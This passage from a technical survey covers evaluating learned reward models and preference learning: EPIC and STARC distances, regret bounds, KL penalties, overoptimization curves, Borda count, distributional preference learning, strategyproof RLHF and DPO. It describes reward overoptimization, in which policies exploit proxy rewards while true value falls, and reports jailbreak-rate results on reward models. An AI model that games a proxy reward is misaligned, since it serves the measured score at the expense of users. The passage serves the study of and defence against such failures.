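where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the experimenter chooses. Potential shaping and added constants cancel out. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

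$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho\big(C(R_1), C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a one-step choice, $\gamma = 0$, and the standard form subtracts the average reward of the available answers. To apply EPIC to the medication example, we include the user's medication status in the state, weight the two groups 70% and 30%, and weight the two answers equally. The table compares four learned rewards with the true one. Its last two columns give the regret of a policy that maximises each learned reward, with and without access to the medication list.

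| Learned reward | EPIC distance | Regret with list | Regret without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer ahead for everyone | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Warning ahead for everyone | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right order for each group, equal stakes | 0.34 | 0 | 1.5 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The reward with the right order but equal stakes has an EPIC distance of 0.34, yet it produces a perfect policy if the policy can read the list. Without the list, the policy must trade one group off against the other, and with equal stakes it favors the majority and never warns.

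Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If one policy is optimal for the true reward $R_1$ and another for the learned reward $R_2$, the true value lost by using the latter is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2).$$

$K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With a uniform distribution over 100 states and 4 actions, the general upper limit on $K$ is 40,000, so the guarantee can be very loose. A large distance does not imply high regret, and the regret can even be zero.

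EPIC also evaluates the reward on combinations of states that may be impossible in practice, and a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions it never saw in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) tries to avoid this problem by using the environment's actual transitions.

Skalse and colleagues also object to EPIC's bound, because it scales with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies achieve nearly the same value. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes potential shaping and any difference in how a reward is spread over possible next states, divides by a measure of size, and takes the distance between the results. Switching from one policy to another, whether or not either is optimal, can lose true value even if the learned reward ranks the second at least as high. They prove that the largest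 such loss, relative to the range of achievable values, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance.

The equal-stakes reward falls under this broader definition. It ranks never warning above always warning, but switching from always warning to never warning loses 0.8 of true value, whether or not some other policy would have been perfect.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions whose true distance is 0, though the estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order. Both methods need the true reward as a function of the context, so they can rarely be used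 outside a controlled task.

### Why a small reward error can mean a large regret

A more common check is the reward model's average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) is about the danger of relying on this check, because low reward error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one answer in 1,000 in the training data confidently gives the wrong dose. That answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores every other answer correctly, and the best of those has a reward of 0.9. The reward model's mean squared error on the training data is only 0.001, because the wrong answer is rare there. But a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the wrong dose every time, so its regret is 0.9.

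Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that shows what this depends on. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's true value, $\hat V(\pi)$ for its value according to the reward model, and $L$ for the mean squared error on the training distribution. Then

$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\big| \le \mathcal{C}(\pi) \sqrt{L}, \qquad \mathcal{C}(\pi) = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}.$$

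The coverage coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of prompts and answers, $D_\pi$, is from that of the training data. It contains a $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows very quickly when the policy favours answers that were rare in training. For the policy that always gives the wrong dose, $\mathcal{C} = \sqrt{1/0.001} \approx 31.6$ and $\sqrt{L} \approx 0.0316$. Their product gives a bound of 1, which equals the gap between the learned value of 1 and the true value of 0.

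A bound on regret follows in two lines. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise the learned value and $\pi^*$ the true value. Since $\hat V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\hat\pi)$,

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \big|V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big| + \big|\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big| \le \big(\mathcal{C}(\pi^*) + \mathcal{C}(\hat\pi)\big)\sqrt{L}.$$

Low error ensures low regret when the training data covers both policies well. If every possible answer makes up at least 1% of the data, $\mathcal{C}$ is at most 10 for a fixed prompt, and a mean squared error of one in a million limits the regret to 0.02. Such coverage is realistic in a small simulation with a handful of actions. But a language model can produce so many different answers that most never occur in the training data, and the bound then doesn't limit the regret.

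The same problem arises with rare users. If the reward model receives the medication list but its training data included few medicated users, its errors about them barely affect $L$, but those errors do more harm if such users are common later.

With hidden context, a policy can have regret even when coverage is perfect. The pooled reward model sees both answers equally often and correctly predicts that 70% of users will choose the plain one. No context-blind model could do better on the usual test, which uses held-out labels. But the pooled model still ranks the two answers incorrectly by average value, and the policy's regret is 1.5. Tang and colleagues' $L$ would include this error because it compares the learned scores with true rewards, but they note that $L$ usually can't be determined from comparisons alone.

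*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the regret of the policy that results from optimising it, rather than by prediction error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy shifts, giving more weight to training answers that the current policy is likely to produce, which improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Neither method supplies missing information about the user.

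### Distance from the starting model

Since trouble comes from moving too far from familiar answers, developers usually add a penalty for doing so. RLHF then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Papers on RLHF often report this KL. It measures how much training has changed the model, and neither the oracle policy nor anyone's preferences enter into it.

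The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting assistant warns half of its users at random, for an average value of 1.1 per user, and the pooled reward scores the plain answer 0.85 higher than the warning. With $\beta = 1$, training moves the assistant to 70% plain answers, and its value drops to 0.94. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gives the plain answer 98.6% of the time, and its value drops to 0.71. The penalty limits the damage here only because the starting model happened to be better than the policy the reward favours. If the assistant had almost never warned users at the start, the same penalty would have made that behaviour harder to correct.

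Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out when staying close to a starting policy is enough. They assume that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ on the starting policy's behaviour. If a new policy improves the learned reward by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

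standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed gain is 0.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$ the bound is negative and guarantees no gain at all.

The correlation is negative on the painkiller question alone, so the theorem does not apply there. The correlation may well be high across a dataset of mostly uncontroversial questions. Average true reward can then rise while medicated users who ask about painkillers do worse than before.

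Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the usual RLHF penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions, can fail to capture the effects of many small changes. In simulated insulin dosing, a policy can stay close to the starting policy at every step and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise $\chi^2$ divergence in the states and actions that the policy reaches over time. The starting policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. The best KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4, no better than the starting policy, while the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions gave −47.6.

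When a chatbot gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and switching from KL to $\chi^2$ made little difference. The score was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with $\chi^2$, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 for training with no penalty.

### Overoptimization curves

A plot of true value against KL divergence from the starting model often rises and then falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that lets one compute such a curve. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

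Before training, the average quality is 0.74. Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and average quality rises to 0.82 at a KL of 0.32 nats. Stronger optimisation favours the rare answer with the highest reward. At 3.05 nats, the model gives that answer 86% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure these curves systematically in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on them. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the results fitted

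$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

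Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. But reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-$n$ only at a much higher KL, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

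Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varied small simulated environments and reward functions, and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

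They explain the fall geometrically. The value of a policy is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces. Inside the shape, moving in the direction of the proxy also increases the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the direction that most increases the proxy may decrease the true reward.

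Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their idealised model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL from the starting model. More optimisation therefore helps only until $K$ is about $\ln M$. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

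Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gold scores far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It fitted only slightly better than $\ln M$, and with noisy labels and the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted marginally better. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

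Gold-model experiments can miss failures caused by hidden context, because the gold model gives each answer the same score no matter who asked. A gold model trained on pooled comparisons would score the plain painkiller answer higher, just as the proxy does. The gap between the two models would be zero even as the policy stopped warning medicated users.

Current systems still show a gap between proxy and true reward where true reward can be measured independently. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero, and answers grew by 87 words on average. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to forecast the human benefit before optimisation begins, using several ratings of the same items. It covers only small departures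 from the starting model.

### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | What the experimenter needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | True rewards on a common scale; frequency of each context | Which users bear the loss |
| Worst-case regret | True rewards in each context | How common the contexts are |
| Pooled KL | Overall frequency of each answer | Whether the right users get each answer |
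| Within-context KL | Oracle's and policy's probabilities in each context | Stakes; differences between policies that never give the right answer in some context |
| Within-context total variation | Same as within-context KL | Stakes |
| Overall accuracy | Labelled comparisons | Failure on conflict pairs, if they are rare |
| Conflict-pair accuracy | Context of each comparison | Stakes; how often conflicts occur in use |
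| EPIC | True reward for each context; a coverage distribution | Whether the policy can observe the context |
| STARC | True reward for each context; the environment's transitions | How likely the worst case is |
| Reward error on training data | True rewards for the training answers | Errors on answers or users that later become common |
| KL from the starting model | Probabilities under both models | What people wanted |
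| Overoptimization curve | True or gold scores at several stages of training | Differences between contexts that the gold score averages away |

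## What does standard preference learning do when the context is hidden?

A reward model that does not receive the hidden context must give each answer a single score. With two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score, as in the medication example. With three or more, the scores also depend on how each answer does against all the others. The top score can then go to an answer that loses a direct vote to another answer and has a lower average utility than that answer.

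### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out exactly which order the scores follow. Suppose annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the reward model can represent any set of scores. Then fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count,

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

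where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, and $p(a,a) = ½$.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a, b) \quad \text{for every option } a.$$

So the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each option. The function $S(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same for every option and increases with $t$. The equation becomes $S(r(a)) = |\mathcal{A}| \cdot \text{BC}(a)$, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Developers sometimes add a penalty on large scores, but this only adds another increasing term to $S$, so the order stays the same.

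The model gets the totals right but can get individual pairs wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Sixty percent of people value option $a$ at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value option $b$ at 3, and the other 10% value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at 0. Everyone values option $c$ at 2.

| Option | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted score (with $c$ at 0) |
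|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| $b$ | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| $c$ | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A 60% majority prefers $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, and $a$ has by far the highest average utility. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, which gives $b$ a higher total win rate across its two comparisons than $a$. The fitted scores therefore imply that people choose $a$ over $b$ only 46% of the time, and a policy trained on these scores would pick $b$.

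In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner in favour of an option that few people rank low. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this may be part of why trained models can feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training.

Developers could use a different voting rule by training a classifier to predict the win rate for each pair and applying the rule to its predictions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this works for Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority and would choose $a$ here. Among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, it works only for Borda count, because pairwise win rates do not determine the results of the others.

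### When the scores agree with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options by average utility if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. The noise is the deviation $\varepsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar u(a)$ of option $a$'s utility in context $z$ from its average $\bar u(a)$. The proof also assumes that the difference between two options' deviations can fall arbitrarily close to zero on either side.

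To see why, suppose $\bar u(a) > \bar u(b)$. Then $a$ beats $b$ more than half the time. It also beats any third option at least as often as $b$ does, because the noise is the same and $a$ has a higher average. So $a$ has a higher Borda count.

Lapses of attention might roughly satisfy this condition, but differences in what people need usually don't. For example, most college applicants benefit about equally from an answer explaining application deadlines, while an answer about a grant is vital to some and useless to others, so the deviations are much larger for the grant answer.

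When the condition fails, a better algorithm may not help, because comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank options by average utility. Suppose $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Half the people choose $b$ over $a$ in both populations, so the data are identical. But the average utility of $b$ is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so any deterministic algorithm must rank the options incorrectly for one of them.

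The people in this example choose without error, so their choices carry no information about how strongly they feel. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula do carry some, because people with more at stake choose more consistently. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, under any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine which option is better on average. Suppose 30% of users prefer $b$ by 5 and 70% prefer $a$ by 0.9. Then $b$ wins about half the comparisons and is better on average by 0.87. If instead 30% prefer $a$ by 5 and 70% prefer $b$ by 0.9, $b$ still wins about half the comparisons but is worse on average by 0.87.

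Other kinds of data can avoid this problem. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would converge to the average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average difference in utility from comparisons and how long each person took to decide.

### Minorities with large stakes

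The Pell Grant example shows what these results mean for a minority. Suppose information about the grant inconveniences the 80% of customers from high-income families, lowering each one's utility by 1, and raises each low-income student's utility by $v$. Including it raises average utility whenever $0.2v > 0.8$, or $v > 4$. But if everyone chooses without error, they choose it in 20% of the comparisons whether $v$ is 1 or 1,000.

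Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the difference between the two rules with the identity

$$\text{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a, z))\big],$$

where $F_z(x)$ is the share of options that a person in context $z$ values below $x$, with ties counting half. Borda count replaces each person's utility with the option's percentile in that person's own ranking. A student who cannot afford college without the grant therefore has no more influence than one who finds the information mildly useful, if both rank it first.

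That limit on influence can also be a good thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 1% of annotators value an inflammatory answer at 1,000 and everyone else values it at −5. Its average utility is about 5, so a system that maximised the average would choose it over a harmless answer worth 4 to everyone, while Borda count would favour the harmless one.

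Shirali and colleagues defend average utility on narrower grounds. A group's choices determine its rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group can therefore give different results for the same preferences. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. Shirali and colleagues weight all users equally, but they acknowledge that the choice of weights is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. In the Pell Grant case, that would make it easier for the grant information to win.

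### A synthetic test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on a task where they knew the true utilities. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and $z$ is a fair coin flip. An option $a$ is worth $a$ in both contexts if it is below 0.8; otherwise, it is worth $2a$ in one context and 0 in the other. The average utility of every option $a$ is therefore $a$, so the best option on average is 1.

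An option below 0.8 has a Borda count of $a + 0.1$, because it beats every smaller option and, half the time, also beats the options in the top fifth. An option in the top fifth has a count of $0.5a + 0.05$, because half the time it is worth nothing and can only tie with the others in its region. The count rises towards 0.9 as $a$ approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at $a = 0.8$. At $a = 1$ it is 0.55, the same as at $a = 0.45$.

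A neural network trained on comparisons from this task learned scores that closely followed the Borda count. Hadfield-Menell (2023) explains in a talk about the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, that the learned utility peaks just before the noisy region. Maximising it would give an average utility of about 0.8 instead of 1. Some designers might accept that loss, since option 1 is worth nothing to half the people. But with ordinary training, the loss occurs without anyone having decided to accept it.

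### Distributional preference learning

When each answer gets a single score, one that everyone finds mediocre can score the same as one that divides people. To capture the difference, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a probability distribution over utilities for each answer. The spread is meant to represent variation between contexts, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

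The simpler version outputs a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ for each answer and treats its utility as normally distributed. For two answers $a$ and $b$, let $m$ be the mean of $a$ minus the mean of $b$, and let $v$ be the sum of their variances. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\ln \Phi\big(m / \sqrt{v}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The value inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw for $a$ exceeds one for $b$. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that $a$ wins 76% of the time. Raising the standard deviation of $a$ to 3 lowers this to 62%. An answer that often loses to weak answers and often beats strong ones therefore ends up with a large standard deviation.

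The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utilities (ten in the language model experiments). Its loss is also computed from the probability that one draw exceeds the other, with ties counting half. On the synthetic task, both versions learned a wide spread for the options above 0.8. The categorical version put its probability at the two ends of the scale, close to the true distribution.

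DPL is still limited by what comparisons can reveal. For a single pair with a 70% win rate, the data determine only that the fraction inside $\Phi$ is 0.52, which is possible with any spread. The loss also treats the two answers' utilities as independent, although a real annotator judges both in the same context. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities.

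They summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma(a)^2\big]},$$

where the variance and the expectation are over answers. This is the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain. A value of 1 would mean that the hidden context has no effect. With the true utilities of the synthetic task, $r^2$ is only about 0.34, although $z$ matters for just a fifth of the options.

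A low $r^2$ shows that something outside the input affects the labels but doesn't identify it, since careless labelling and real disagreement both lower $r^2$. Hadfield-Menell sees detection as the main use of DPL and thinks a high variance should prompt developers to examine their data more closely and perhaps record more of the context.

### Jailbreaks and competing objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried DPL on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

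In the original data, the prompts often revealed the context. Most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to elicit bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, so the reward models learned to score each type of prompt by the matching objective. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer revealed which objective applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Relabelling gives a cleaner test, but it probably makes the problem look worse than it was in the original data.

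The reward models were based on Llama 2 (7B) and tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test case paired a safe response with a jailbroken one. The jailbreak rate is the share of cases in which the reward model scored the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model scored the human annotators' preferred response higher.

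| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

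The mixture of objectives was detectable as a drop in $r^2$. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the combined data. The corresponding values for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models' values differ so much on the same data, a single $r^2$ is hard to interpret, and the useful evidence is the drop within each model.

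DPL alone slightly raised the jailbreak rate. The improvement came from risk aversion, which here means scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. In one example, the user asks for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The DPL model gives the jailbroken response a higher mean than the refusal because it is more helpful, but also a higher variance because it is harmful. If the jailbroken response had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the refusal had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their 1st percentiles would be about −1.3 and −0.2, so the refusal would score higher.

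For the categorical model, risk-averse scoring reduced the jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points. These rates only measure which of two existing responses a reward model scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models, and a policy might learn to produce harmful responses that the risk-averse score fails to penalise. The models and jailbreaks date from 2023, so the absolute rates do not apply to current chatbots.

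Risk aversion is also based on the assumption that disagreement is a sign of danger. That assumption makes sense for instructions on cutting down a stop sign. In the synthetic task, however, risk aversion would avoid the whole region above 0.8, which contains the options with the highest average utility.

### The incentive to misreport

When many people's comparisons determine one policy, some people may get a result they like better by lying. Borda count is known to be vulnerable to this. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, X, Z. If everyone is honest, X has a Borda count of 0.70 and Y has 0.63. If the 40% falsely report Y, Z, X, the Borda count of X falls to 0.57 and Y wins, even though 60% of annotators still prefer X to Y.

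Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how far training methods can prevent such manipulation. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that two existing methods designed for labellers with different preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of them, which tries to maximise the labellers' average utility, a single strategic labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and takes control of the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that affects nobody's utility.

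However, with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which in this setting leaves only two kinds of strategyproof rule. Either one fixed labeller always gets their way, or the rule always chooses between the same two options. The first kind gives low average utility if everyone else wants something different, and the second does if both options are nearly worthless.

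A method that can choose at random can pick a labeller by lottery and follow that person's preferences. Nobody then gains by lying. This rule is known as random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a strategyproof mechanism. In the medication example, it would mean warning 30% of users at random, which gives 0.94, compared with 1.5 for warning everyone.

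Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates a separate reward function for each labeller, takes the median of each parameter, and chooses a policy that does well under pessimistic assumptions about the estimation error. The median limits manipulation because a labeller whose estimate is already above it cannot raise it by exaggerating further. With enough labellers and data from each, the gain from lying becomes small and the policy approaches the optimum. But this requires that policies can adjust each feature independently and that developers know which labeller made each comparison. The pooled datasets that cause the problem often lack that information.

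It is unclear how often annotators would manipulate the result. Contractors who label answers to strangers' questions have little reason to, but users who expect their ratings to shape an assistant they depend on have more.

### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward model. It treats the quantity

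$$\hat r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

as the reward of answer $y$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. DPO then adjusts the policy so that these rewards explain the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss has the same form as before, so the Borda count theorem carries over. DPO raises the probability of an answer most, relative to the starting model, if it has the highest Borda count.

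The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, determines how strongly the policy favors the majority's answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that with two possible answers, both RLHF and DPO raise the population's preferences to the power $1/\beta$. $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the starting model gives both equally often, a policy trained with a $\beta$ of 0.01 gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

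Shirali and colleagues also point out that if annotators don't see all answers equally often, the relevant Borda count is an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the dataset. It therefore depends on how developers sampled the answers. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and have the following rewards.

| Answer | Type A | Type B | Average |
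|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If $y_3$ makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, DPO correctly favours $y_2$. If $y_3$ makes up 4%, DPO favours $y_1$. This happens even with unlimited data. $y_1$ and $y_2$ are almost tied head to head, with $y_1$ winning 49.8% of the time, so a small increase in how often $y_3$ is sampled can change the order, because $y_1$ does better against $y_3$ than $y_2$ does.

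Shirali and colleagues tested whether this matters outside constructed examples, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for different political groups from how often each group gave each answer, then calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, the required change was less than 0.23 in total variation. The survey respondents did not compare pairs of answers, so the win rates depend on the assumed model of choice.

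Shirali and colleagues also look at how much annotator information would solve the problem. A small amount already helps. The average win rate across users is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}(\Delta_u),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the difference in reward for user $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. Standard DPO uses only the first term. Anonymous data cannot reveal the variance in the second, but pairs of comparisons by the same person can, because they show how strongly one person's choices are correlated. In the earlier example, where 30% of users prefer $b$ by 5 and 70% prefer $a$ by 0.9, the first term alone predicts that $b$ wins 70% of comparisons. The corrected formula predicts 39%, which is closer to the true 50% but still well off.

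With more information, an exact solution exists. Suppose a representative of every user type labels each pair of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all $k$ types choose $y_2$ rather than all choosing $y_1$ are

$$\prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{k \bar\Delta}.$$

The unanimous comparisons therefore reveal the average difference in reward. A version of DPO trained only on them is consistent, meaning it converges to the best policy as the data grow.

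However, this method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three user types, any consistent loss function of the kind they consider must do the same. The method discards the largest share of comparisons on conflict pairs. If two types prefer opposite answers by 5 each, they agree only about 1.3% of the time, and only when one of them chooses against their own preference. If people never made such errors, the method would learn nothing from conflict pairs.

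In an experiment with Llama 3 (8B), Shirali and colleagues simulated three user types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. However, they resampled the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard unanimous labels are to collect.

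A more practical method is to train a reward model for each user type, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. It is consistent and uses all the comparisons, but developers must know each annotator's type and train and store several reward models.

### How much average utility can be lost

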